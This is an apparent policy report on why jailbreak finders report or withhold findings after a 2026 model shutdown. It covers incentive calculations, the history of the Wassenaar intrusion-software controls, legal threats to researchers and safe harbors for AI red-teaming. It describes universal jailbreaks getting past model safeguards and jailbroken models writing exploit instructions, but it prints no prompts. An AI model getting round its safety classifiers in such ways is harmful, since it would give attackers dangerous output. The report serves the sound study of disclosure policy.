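The July claim was larger than the June one, because this jailbreak was supposed to be universal. Pliny put off publication but invited experts and people working on policy to contact him, which left private disclosure open. This resembles an embargo, except that in an embargo the finder normally approaches the developer first.

Pliny says the jailbreak exists, but no developer, government body or independent tester appears to have confirmed it publicly. It is also unclear from public sources what he did with it afterwards, including whether he gave it to anyone, and whether a developer has since fixed the flaw.

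The claim is plausible, but how remarkable it is depends on which models the technique works on. Anthropic said in June that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But FAR.AI estimated that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak, so a universal jailbreak for either would not have been unusual. Attack methods were also improving. CNAS (2026) notes that UK AISI developed a new one in February 2026 for closed models, whose internal parameters attackers cannot see.

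The statement can also be read less favorably. In June Pliny published examples, and Anthropic was able to dispute them. In July he published none, so he could get the attention a universal jailbreak brings without the risk of being refuted. Nothing suggests that he was bluffing, and holding back a jailbreak is a real sacrifice for someone whose reputation comes from publishing them. But the statement is stronger evidence of his fears than of the jailbreak itself.

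His fear of "more" bans had some basis beyond Fable 5. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported Fable 5's return alongside the government's decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI said in its June 26 announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and expected a general release within weeks. A staged launch that a company agrees to in advance is much milder than an order that takes a model offline in an afternoon, and it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a jailbreak report. Still, anyone following the news had seen the government restrict two leading models in one month.

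### When reporting is worthwhile

A simple calculation shows when fear of a ban makes silence the better choice. Let F be the value that the finder puts on getting the flaw fixed, and P the personal cost of reporting it, such as time, trouble with the company or the risk of a lawsuit. Let C be the harm that the finder expects from an excessive restriction, and q the probability that the report leads to one. If silence counts as zero, reporting is worthwhile when

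F − P > qC, or equivalently q < (F − P) / C.

If F = 10, P = 1 and C = 200, the threshold is 9/200, or 4.5%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With these values, a finder who believes more than about one report in 22 leads to an excessive restriction should keep quiet, even though the benefit of the fix is ten times the burden of reporting.

The threshold is this low because C is large. In the example, the finder thinks a ban is 20 times as bad as the fix is good. That ratio isn't absurd, because a fix typically blocks one technique among many, whereas a ban takes the model away from everyone, including people who use it to repair software. A ban may also help competitors. According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after the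 shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%. A finder like Pliny, who objects to restricting models at all, would presumably set C higher. Someone who saw two weeks without Fable 5 as a nuisance might set C at 50, which would raise the threshold to 18%.

The threshold is higher for more serious jailbreaks. If F is 100 instead of 10, it rises to 49.5%, and few people would think a ban that likely. On these numbers, fear of bans should mostly suppress reports of middling importance. Universal jailbreaks are a harder case, because what makes a fix valuable also makes a strong government reaction more likely, so q rises with F. But if a jailbreak is dangerous enough, taking the model offline for a while may be the right response, and then the restriction isn't excessive and should not count towards C. The finder has to judge this alone, usually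 without knowing what else the government knows.

### How one shutdown changes the estimate

Before June 2026, a finder had no example of a jailbreak report that led to a ban and might reasonably have put q at 1%. How far a single shutdown should move that guess depends on how much evidence was behind it. A standard way to represent this in Bayesian statistics is to treat the guess as if it came from a number of earlier reports. If the initial guess is m and it carries the weight of n reports, then after one more report that ends in a ban the new estimate is

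(mn + 1) / (n + 1).

If m is 1% and n is 20, q rises to 1.2/21, or 5.7%. That is above the 4.5% threshold, so a finder who would have reported in May keeps quiet in July. If n is 100, q rises only to 2/101, or about 2%, and the finder still reports. The finder's decision changes when n is about 27 reports.

By this reasoning, an experienced jailbreaker like Pliny should be hard to frighten, since he had jailbroken models for years without causing a ban. He might answer that his earlier jailbreaks are poor evidence about 2026, because the models were weaker and the government had never used export controls in this way. That seems fair. The shutdown could affect veterans as well as beginners, partly because a change of policy can make a long record worth much less.

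The estimate can also fall again. In the example with n at 20, six further reports without a ban would bring q back to 4.4%, just under the threshold. But the finder has to hear about those reports, and reports that don't lead to a ban get little attention. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert testing, and OpenAI has said that it dealt with the problem before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the institute could not properly test the final version, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. For estimating q, however, what matters is that a government body found a universal jailbreak and the model was released anyway. Many more people heard about Fable 5 than about this case, so finders who judge by the news will probably overestimate q, especially if they ignore how much the administration's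 existing quarrel with Anthropic contributed to the Fable 5 decision.

### Choosing whom to tell

The chance of a ban depends on who receives the report, but the calculation so far doesn't distinguish between recipients. The table uses the same illustrative values, with C at 200 and q at 5.7% for a report that goes straight to the government.

| Choice | F | P | q | F − P − qC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
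| Tell the government | 10 | 1 | 5.7% | −2.4 |
| Tell a developer that passes on half its reports | 10 | 1 | 2.9% | +3.3 |
| Publish | 10 | −3 | 5.7% | +1.6, less any misuse before the fix |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Telling the developer is the best option here, but it does not remove the risk of a ban. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has committed to quickly sharing the jailbreaks it discovers with the government. Even if the company forwards only some reports, this affects finders, because they can't know in advance which ones. Officials would probably react less strongly to a forwarded report than to a direct one, since the developer can include its own assessment and perhaps a finished fix, but the table treats both the same.

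The developer also has to act on the report, or F is zero. In the example, telling the developer is better than silence only if the developer fixes the flaw at least two times in three. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. Five months later, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a security researcher complained that the company does not answer people who point out its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but a finder who believed it was typical would have little reason to accept even a small risk of a ban.

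For publication, the table sets P at −3 because recognition can turn the personal cost into a gain. That makes publishing look better than telling the government, as long as hardly anyone misuses the technique before the developer fixes it. But publishing may make a ban more likely than the table assumes. On Anthropic's draft scale, a public technique gets the top score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, so the same jailbreak may rate as more severe after publication. If officials came to rely on such a scale, keeping a technique confidential would lower q. This might not help with every universal jailbreak, because Anthropic can raise the final rating when a flaw will take a long time to fix.

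In June, the ban followed a private report from Amazon, while Pliny's public post brought a denial from Anthropic and no known action from the government. On that evidence, talking to officials was the riskier choice. Pliny nevertheless held back publication in July and invited policy people to contact him. He may have thought that he could explain how serious the jailbreak was in a private conversation, whereas a viral post would pressure officials to act. He may also have believed, as 0DIN did, that publicity caused the first ban.

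A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models can also report it through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has published a note on two such jailbreaks. One of them affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A coordinated report reaches all the developers and makes it harder to treat the flaw as one company's failure. This might well make a government less likely to restrict a single model, though no case has tested this.

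It makes little difference if the finder expects somebody else to report the same flaw. If there is an even chance of that, the finder's own report does half as much good, but it also adds only half as much to the risk of a ban, because the other report might have caused one anyway. The personal cost stays the same, so the threshold falls slightly, from 4.5% to 4%. It makes more difference if the other person is an attacker who will use the flaw and tell nobody, because the fix is then worth more. If F doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 9.5%.

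### Other motives for silence and for reporting

Fear of misuse would also have justified keeping the July jailbreak from the public. People can misuse a working universal jailbreak whatever the government does, and jailbreakers with no interest in politics withhold prompts for this reason. Someone worried only about misuse has good reason to tell the developer privately and at once, because a fix ends the danger, while someone worried about bans may hesitate if the developer shares reports with the government. Knowing whether Pliny told the developers concerned would therefore help show why he held the jailbreak back. Without that information, the main evidence for his motive is his own account, and he may have had both fears.

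Some finders want a model restricted, perhaps because they think it too dangerous to be on the market or because they work for a competitor. For them C is negative, and a higher chance of a ban makes reporting more attractive. If such a finder values a ban at 200 and puts its probability at 5.7%, the expected gain is 11.4, which would justify reporting a jailbreak even if fixing it were worth nothing. These finders also have a reason to exaggerate their findings.

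A shutdown could therefore change who reports to the government, as well as how many do. Finders who value the model would stop reporting, while those who want it gone would have more reason to report. Officials might receive as many reports as before but be less able to trust them. This is an inference from incentives, and no published data on reports to governments show whether it has happened.

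### Whether other finders have gone quiet

Pliny is the only clear case of a finder saying publicly that the shutdown changed what they disclose. In June, Axios reported security experts' warnings about what developers might do, but those experts did not discuss their own decisions to report a jailbreak.

The shutdown did not deter everyone from disclosing findings. 0DIN announced its 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks within days and said it expected to find more once the model came back. FAR.AI published its cost estimates in July. The researcher who later complained about Anthropic's silence described several ways past its chatbots' protections that same month with collaborators from CERT/CC's parent institute, according to iGuRu.gr. But organisations that test models for a living gain customers or standing from announcing what they find, so they may be the last to stop. An individual with less to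 gain could decide to withhold a finding.

Public statements are also a poor way to count people who have decided to say nothing, because most would have no reason to announce it and an announcement might bring the official attention they were trying to avoid. The number of jailbreak reports that developers receive would be better evidence, especially if it fell after June 12 while the number of testers stayed the same. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 doesn't allow that comparison, because the company launched it only when the model returned.

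## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

People who report security flaws had faced one dispute over export controls before the Fable 5 directive. In 2013 a group of governments agreed to restrict trade in spyware, but their wording also covered part of what someone who finds a flaw typically sends to the vendor. The governments took four years to agree on an exemption for flaw reports. The United States withdrew its first proposed rule in 2015, and its replacement took effect only in March 2022.

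### The Wassenaar controls of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that keeps common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree to require an export licence for anything on the lists. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) points out that the group can't bind its members. Each country writes the controls into its own law, so the same item can face stricter controls in one country than in another.

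Britain and France proposed the 2013 additions. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), submitted jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and three other groups, also cites leaked documents from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, whose customers included Sudan and Russia. These groups were among the critics of the rule who still wanted a narrower version of it.

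The members defined intrusion software as programs built or adapted to evade monitoring tools or to overcome a device's "protective countermeasures". The programs must also either extract or alter data, or change another program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The members listed the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. They also listed the "technology" for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which can include a page of written instructions.

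Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, found that the definition of intrusion software was both too broad and too narrow. Read literally, it could cover vulnerability scanners and forensic tools. But it would miss many exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because many flaws can be exploited without running outside instructions.

### A flaw report that crosses a border

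Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a German company's program and sends the company a report describing the flaw and its cause. The researcher attaches a working demonstration, which is code that gets past the program's protections and makes it run the researcher's own instructions. The researcher also includes notes on how to build such code, so that the company's engineers can reproduce the attack and check that their repair stops it.

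The demonstration fits the definition of intrusion software, but the researcher can send it freely because intrusion software itself is not on the list. The notes are a problem because they are information for developing intrusion software, and emailing them to Germany is an export. If US law followed the 2013 wording literally, the researcher would have to apply for a licence and wait for an answer before explaining the attack to the people who could fix it. Showing the notes to a foreign colleague in the next office could also need a licence, as a deemed export.

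Publishing the notes would need no licence, because US export rules generally don't cover public information. The researcher could therefore post them on a website, where attackers would also read them, but could not send them privately to the vendor without a licence. Coordinated disclosure requires telling the vendor before publishing.

### The US draft of 2015

In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. The controlled technology explicitly included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The proposal also set a policy of presumptive denial for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that have no fix yet. Newly discovered flaws nearly always have no fix, so officials might have made a researcher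 wait for a decision and then refused the application. The draft also promised favorable review for commercial partners in some allied countries, and a reader could not easily tell which policy would apply to a bug report.

Officials said the controls would honor the United States' commitment to the Wassenaar lists, and that common rules would keep American companies on equal terms with competitors in other member states. In the draft, they also cited national security and the promotion of human rights abroad. They asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, so they seem to have expected some problems.

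Within a month they had published answers to common questions. *Wassenaar Arrangement FAQ published*, a thread on the forum of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, quotes the most relevant answer. Sending exploit code and the accompanying technical data to a software maker would not need a licence, provided the sender understood that the information would become public. EFF objected that vendors never publish many of the flaws they hear about, or publish only some of the details. It asked what would happen if a vendor planned to fix a flaw without disclosing it. It also found a contradiction, because under another answer, information on preparing an exploit for delivery did need a licence.

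The bureau received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, since the rule could cover emails, bug trackers and some in-person conversations. "You should never need a license when you report a bug," two of its employees wrote, in a post quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*. Google had a commercial interest in avoiding the paperwork, but human rights groups that favored controls on spyware also wanted changes. Anderson and his co-signers proposed limiting the technology control to transfers to governments or for military or police use, which would have exempted the report to the German company. EFF added that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting at all. Part of the problem, then, was how American officials had implemented the entry.

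The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in July 2015.

### Whether disclosure fell

Most of the objections were predictions, and nobody could observe the results of the American draft because it never took effect. But other members had already adopted the controls, and in two cases from 2015, people changed what they did in response.

The larger case involved Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative sponsored the Pwn2Own hacking contests, bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to vendors. In 2015 HP withdrew from the mobile contest planned for Tokyo that November. Jewel Timpe, an HP manager, told the security news site Threatpost that Japan's rules offered no clear way to get licences in real time, as the contest required. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal fees, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

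Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called HP's withdrawal the first genuine research casualty of the new wording. He said the contest would continue and that he was looking for others to pay for the flaws. Canada also belongs to Wassenaar, but HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring and planned to return because Timpe and Ruiu both found the Canadian rules much clearer. A large company with good lawyers thus gave up an established channel for reporting flaws. The withdrawal doesn't show how many flaws went unreported as a result, since contestants could still have gone to the vendors or another sponsor.

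In the other case, Grant Willcox, who was studying ethical hacking at Northumbria University in England, removed several pages of working exploits from his dissertation before publishing it. The exploits defeated a Microsoft security tool, and he wrote that he could not share them with researchers outside Britain without a licence. Like Pliny, he also had a second good reason to withhold them, because his university's ethics board had forbidden him to release exploits and he feared losing his degree. He told Threatpost that the board might have made the same decision even with time to read the American clarifications.

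If EFF was right about the British rules, Willcox was more cautious than he needed to be, as is common when rules have a chilling effect. He asked the British tax and customs authority for advice, but it referred him to another department without clarifying anything. A student with no money for legal advice may reasonably withhold findings rather than risk misreading the rules.

Neither case shows that reporting fell overall. A better test would have been to compare how many flaws European and American researchers reported to foreign vendors before and after 2015, because the European Union had intrusion software on its control list from that year, while the United States had no such rule until 2022. No such study appears to exist. As late as 2019, Ruohonen and Kimppa described existing knowledge of the trade in offensive security tools as extremely limited. The forecasts were plausible given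 the text of the American draft, but the documented harm amounts to one sponsor's withdrawal and one redacted dissertation.

### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

In March 2016 the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, promised to seek the removal of the intrusion software controls altogether. That December the other members refused even narrower language. The American delegation, which by then included technical experts such as Katie Moussouris, tried again, and in December 2017 it won three changes:

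- The control on tools now covered those designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operated or communicated with it.
- The control on technology no longer applied to information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
- Software limited to providing ordinary updates fell outside the control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called these changes a first step that did not meet every concern. Nearly four years later, it published a US rule, justifying the controls by saying the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or attacks on networks (Federal Register, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). The Commerce Department said it wanted to ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021).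 The rule also created License Exception ACE, a standing permission for most exports to private users in most countries. Officials moved the rule's starting date from January 19 to March 7, 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) covers nearly the same case as the German company example. A researcher may privately send an exploit to a foreign vendor without a licence, even if neither side will publish it, and may include information on how to develop the exploit if the purpose is to fix the flaw. The table compares this with officials' explanation of the 2015 draft.

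| What the US researcher sends | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code, to the German vendor | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished notes on developing it, to the vendor | Licence, unless the notes will become public | No licence, if the purpose is a fix |
| The same notes, to an independent researcher in China | Licence, unless the notes will become public | Probably a licence, unless the research is for publication |

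As the last row shows, the exemption's main limit is that it covers people responsible for making or coordinating a repair, including bug bounty organisers and national response teams, but not a fellow researcher who is merely interested. For foreign governments, the rules depend on what is sent. According to the Federal Register, the exemption for technical information applies whoever the recipient is. Sending a tool for controlling intrusion software to the government of a country such as China generally requires a licence, even when the aim is to get a flaw fixed.

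### How the Fable 5 directive differed

The Wassenaar controls applied to sharing, so a finder could break the law by sending a report. The 2026 directive applied to the product, so it did not require Amazon to get a licence before describing its jailbreak, and the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. In the calculation for Pliny's case, a licence requirement raises P, what the finder personally loses by reporting, while the directive raised q, the chance that a report leads to an excessive restriction. A high P deters anyone who has to bear it, while a high q deters only finders who would regret losing the model.

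Moussouris, who took part in both disputes, argues in Luta Security's article on the Fable 5 controls that both sets of controls harmed defenders without impeding attackers. Both certainly hindered defensive work, but the 2017 remedy, an exemption for vulnerability disclosure, would not have helped in 2026. It protects the person who reports, whereas a finder who fears a model ban needs some assurance about what officials will do after reading the report.

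The Wassenaar fear was also easier to relieve than the fear over the Fable 5 directive, which took effect on the day Anthropic received it. For the Wassenaar controls, officials published a draft rule, took comments for 60 days and withdrew it. The eventual rule came with dozens of written answers that a finder could look up.

### Whether jailbreak details could need a licence

Someone who finds an AI jailbreak might also worry that the 2021 rule covers the jailbreak itself. The bureau's FAQ discusses jailbreaking only for phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions, so whether the rule covers AI jailbreaks can only be inferred from its definitions.

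A jailbreak prompt probably isn't intrusion software. A model's safeguards might count as protective countermeasures, but the prompt is ordinary text, and the model processes it in the usual way. A lawyer could argue that an automated tool for producing jailbreaks comes closer, since it is software and its purpose is to make a system follow instructions it should refuse. Even if that argument succeeded, the disclosure exemption should cover a finder who explains the method to the developer so that it can be fixed, and published details would fall outside the rules. A finder who shared an unpublished method with a researcher in a country such as China would have the least protection.

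The model's output may matter more than the prompt. If a jailbroken model writes unpublished instructions for building an exploit, the transcript could contain controlled technology whether or not the jailbreak itself is controlled. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure fits this case badly, because the AI developer can repair its own safeguards but usually isn't responsible for the flaw in somebody else's software. License Exception ACE would probably still permit sending the transcript to a private developer in most countries. An American sending it to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot might need a licence, and would be safer leaving out the exploit instructions.

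## Legal threats and unpublished findings in security research

The dispute over intrusion software produced two documented cases of people holding back research. Security researchers have feared lawsuits and prosecution for much longer, and the effects of that fear are better documented. An interview study and a survey, both published in 2026, found that some researchers had dropped work or kept findings to themselves. Neither was about AI models, and the participants mostly feared for themselves, whereas Pliny said he feared more bans on models.

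### Interviews with researchers who faced legal risk

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is based on interviews with 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in the United States or Britain. They described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Sunoo Park, a computer scientist and lawyer at New York University, and Daniel Thomas, who studies security at the University of Strathclyde, also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ended in January 2026, five months before the Fable 5 shutdown, according to *Above the Parapets*, an article by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research.

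The participants were volunteers. Park's notice on disclose.io's forum, *Research on legal risk experiences*, asked for good and bad experiences, and for anyone who had had to think seriously about legal risk "even if nothing more came of it". The request wasn't limited to victims, but a researcher who had never worried about the law would have had no reason to reply. The study therefore can't show what share of researchers withhold findings, and Park and Thomas don't use it that way.

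Some participants had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research, and others had suppressed results or withdrawn talks. "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that," one said. More than one had gone to prison on a conviction that was later overturned. Many carried on anyway, usually because they saw the work as a public service, and some felt a duty to report flaws they had found by accident.

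Other researchers kept the flaws they found to themselves, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three participants said they had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and silence, and they could not always tell who was making the offer. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary for the website Lawfare, quotes one who refused after seriously considering what the money would do for their family. An unreported flaw can therefore still reach an attacker if someone buys it, steals it or threatens the person who holds it. The same could happen with jailbreaks, and a finder who announces that they have an unreported one, as Pliny did, lets buyers know whom to approach.

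The interviews don't establish the disclose.io article's claim that stockpiling is happening "at scale". Three offers among 36 volunteers show that stockpiles exist and that some buyers know about them, but not how many stockpiles there are. disclose.io also has an interest in the matter, since the paper recommends its services.

Participants named contract law as a risk far more often than anything else, because ordinary research often breaks the terms of service of the system being studied. The next most common risks were the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, the UK Computer Misuse Act, and fraud, in that order. Pisaniello and colleagues give this ranking without counts because the interviews were too varied to compare numerically.

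Earlier evidence supports this. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, interviewed twenty security researchers, some of whom other participants had suggested. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that these researchers too named the copyright act and the computer fraud act. The two laws can also deter organisations. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, tested internet-connected consumer products and limited both what it tested and what it published because it feared penalties. The institute described this in New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (2021), which argues for changing both laws.

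### A survey of threats

For *Under Pressure* (2026), Dissent Doe and Zack Whittaker surveyed security researchers and journalists about threats they had received. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist behind DataBreaches.net, and Whittaker writes a security newsletter. Their online survey ran from December 20, 2025 to January 18, 2026, and 112 people answered, 90 of them researchers. Doe and Whittaker advertised it on their own sites and on social media, so the sample isn't random, and they expected people who had received threats to be more likely to respond.

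About half of the respondents had received a legal threat. The survey report also gives a figure of 69%, which seems to be a share of only the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind. That would be about 59 people, or 53% of all respondents.

Most of these threats never reached court. Of those threatened, 79% reported an informal threat, such as a call or an email, and 69% a formal letter or demand. Only 17% reported a subpoena or other demand for information, and 8% (roughly five people) a lawsuit.

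Of the respondents who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, and some had avoided a subject without ever receiving a threat. Fear can stop people before they have any work to retract. Researchers who keep a flaw secret won't receive a legal threat over it, so counting threats and retractions misses most of the findings withheld out of fear.

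The 44% figure is also hard to interpret. It includes fear of criminals, some of whom had threatened respondents with violence, and the effects ranged from leaving one's name off a report to dropping a line of research. It doesn't measure how many flaws went unreported.

Some employers retracted work because they did not want to fight a lawsuit, and one researcher delayed publication because their employer would not have backed them. The same constraints may apply to jailbreaks found by staff at consultancies and rival developers, where a legal department can decide what staff disclose.

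### The laws behind the threats

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges, and companies can sue even if they don't. The act doesn't define authorisation, and companies long argued that their terms of service set its limits, so that breaking a website's rules could count as hacking.

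The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. Under the court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person breaks the law by getting into files or databases that are closed to them, but not by using open ones for a forbidden purpose. New America points out that the court did not decide whether a researcher may get past a closed gate in good faith to test it.

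In 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and who take care to avoid harm. But a later administration could withdraw the policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Participants in the interview study worried that several other recent improvements also rest on nonbinding guidance.

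Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress aimed it mainly at pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban can apply to someone who bypasses a lock to inspect a device's code. Good-faith security research has had a temporary exemption since 2015. Officials reconsider the exemption every three years and widened it in 2018. The act separately bans distributing tools made to bypass such locks.

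Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and has no general defence for good-faith research. The government committed in late 2025 to revising it.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) says the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service have become better understood and in some respects much smaller. The paper focuses instead on fraud law, which may cover researchers who use false identities or test accounts. EFF's *Coders' Rights Project* explains that researchers who have already broken a rule have another reason to keep quiet, because reporting the flaw reveals how they found it.

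By July 2026, disclose.io's archive *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed legal threats against good-faith researchers. Four students in Malta emailed FreeHour about flaws in its timetabling app, set a 90-day deadline and asked whether they might get a bounty. Police raided the homes of three of them. FreeHour said its lawyers had advised it to report the email as a possible threat because it mentioned payment and a deadline. Both are common in coordinated disclosure, but a company that has never received such an email may not be able to tell it from extortion, which HackerOne excludes from its standard safe harbor. In Germany, a court fined a programmer €3,000 over a flaw he had reported to the software's maker. He said he had found the database password by opening a file in a text editor.

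Some cases in the archive are less one-sided. In May 2026 a hacker known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws and code to exploit them. Microsoft replied with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with law enforcement, which many security researchers took as a threat. The company later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone. According to Lawfare, the hacker alleges that Microsoft had first deleted the account they used to report bugs.

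The archive probably misses most legal threats. Doe and Whittaker's small survey alone reached about 47 researchers who had received one, and a company that sends a private letter has little reason to publicise it.

### Why jailbreaks fit these laws badly

A jailbreaker usually has a valid account and types text into the box provided. Under *Van Buren*, breaking the usage policy this way should not be a crime in itself. A developer could argue that a safety classifier is a closed gate and that a jailbreak gets around it, but the classifier controls what the model will write, while the ruling was about access to files and databases. The copyright claim looks even weaker, because an answer about chemistry isn't a copyrighted work that the developer has locked away. These are inferences from the wording of the laws, and a court may not agree. OpenAI made an accusation of hacking in court in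 2024, when it asked a judge to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and objected to how the newspaper had tested its model.

Breach of contract is much more likely. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking. A developer can close a violator's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised other people's work. Replacing an account could be difficult because companies also blocked the user's credit card and email address. Many researchers need the same account for all their other work, so losing it disrupts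 more than one project.

The group also said that some colleagues shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and that some chose to test milder problems than they otherwise might have. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who were proposing a remedy. They acknowledged that it left out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so it may understate the effect.

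Protections written for security research may not cover people who test AI models for jailbreaks. The Justice Department's policy refers to security flaws, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code is easier to describe as a security flaw than one that produces hate speech or instructions for a weapon. Generating some output is also a crime in some places, whatever the tester's purpose and even with the developer's permission.

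### Safe harbors for AI research

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, such as keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not penalise those testers' accounts, and it would reinstate any that it suspended by mistake. For both promises, they wanted somebody other than the company to have a say in what counts as good faith, a decision Meta and Anthropic had reserved to themselves. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

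The main difficulty is that a researcher and a criminal can send the same prompt. This matters less for the legal promise, because a court can look at what the person did afterwards, and someone who used the answers or sold the technique would lose protection. But a developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the requests are still coming in. If it exempts everyone who claims to be a researcher, attackers will make that claim too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits approve people in advance, or that an independent reviewer hear appeals after a suspension. Advance approval would work well enough for academics but not for a pseudonymous jailbreaker like Pliny, who might also have to give up the pseudonym to appeal.

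Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety after seeing a draft, though the scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection. Research programmes don't necessarily provide that protection. OpenAI's programme gives safety researchers up to $1,000 in credits, but they must still follow its standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

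In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard promise that its customers can choose to adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it authorises good-faith AI research, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only that company's own systems, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would need four such promises. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the promise.

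Under its disclosure policy at the time, Anthropic accepted testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability and told researchers not to reveal a flaw to the public or to "a third party" without notifying the company. Read literally, "a third party" includes a government. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing. Stricter conditions are common in bounty programmes, many of which use NDAs. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) endorses lawyer Kendra Albert's argument that such agreements silence researchers while leaving companies free not to fix anything.

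New rules for AI developers have done little for researchers who test models without an invitation. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in most cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that these evaluators must follow strict confidentiality protocols. In the United States, disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that all ten of the advanced AI bills it examined regulate developers, and that none has a safe harbor for people who use AI models in security research.

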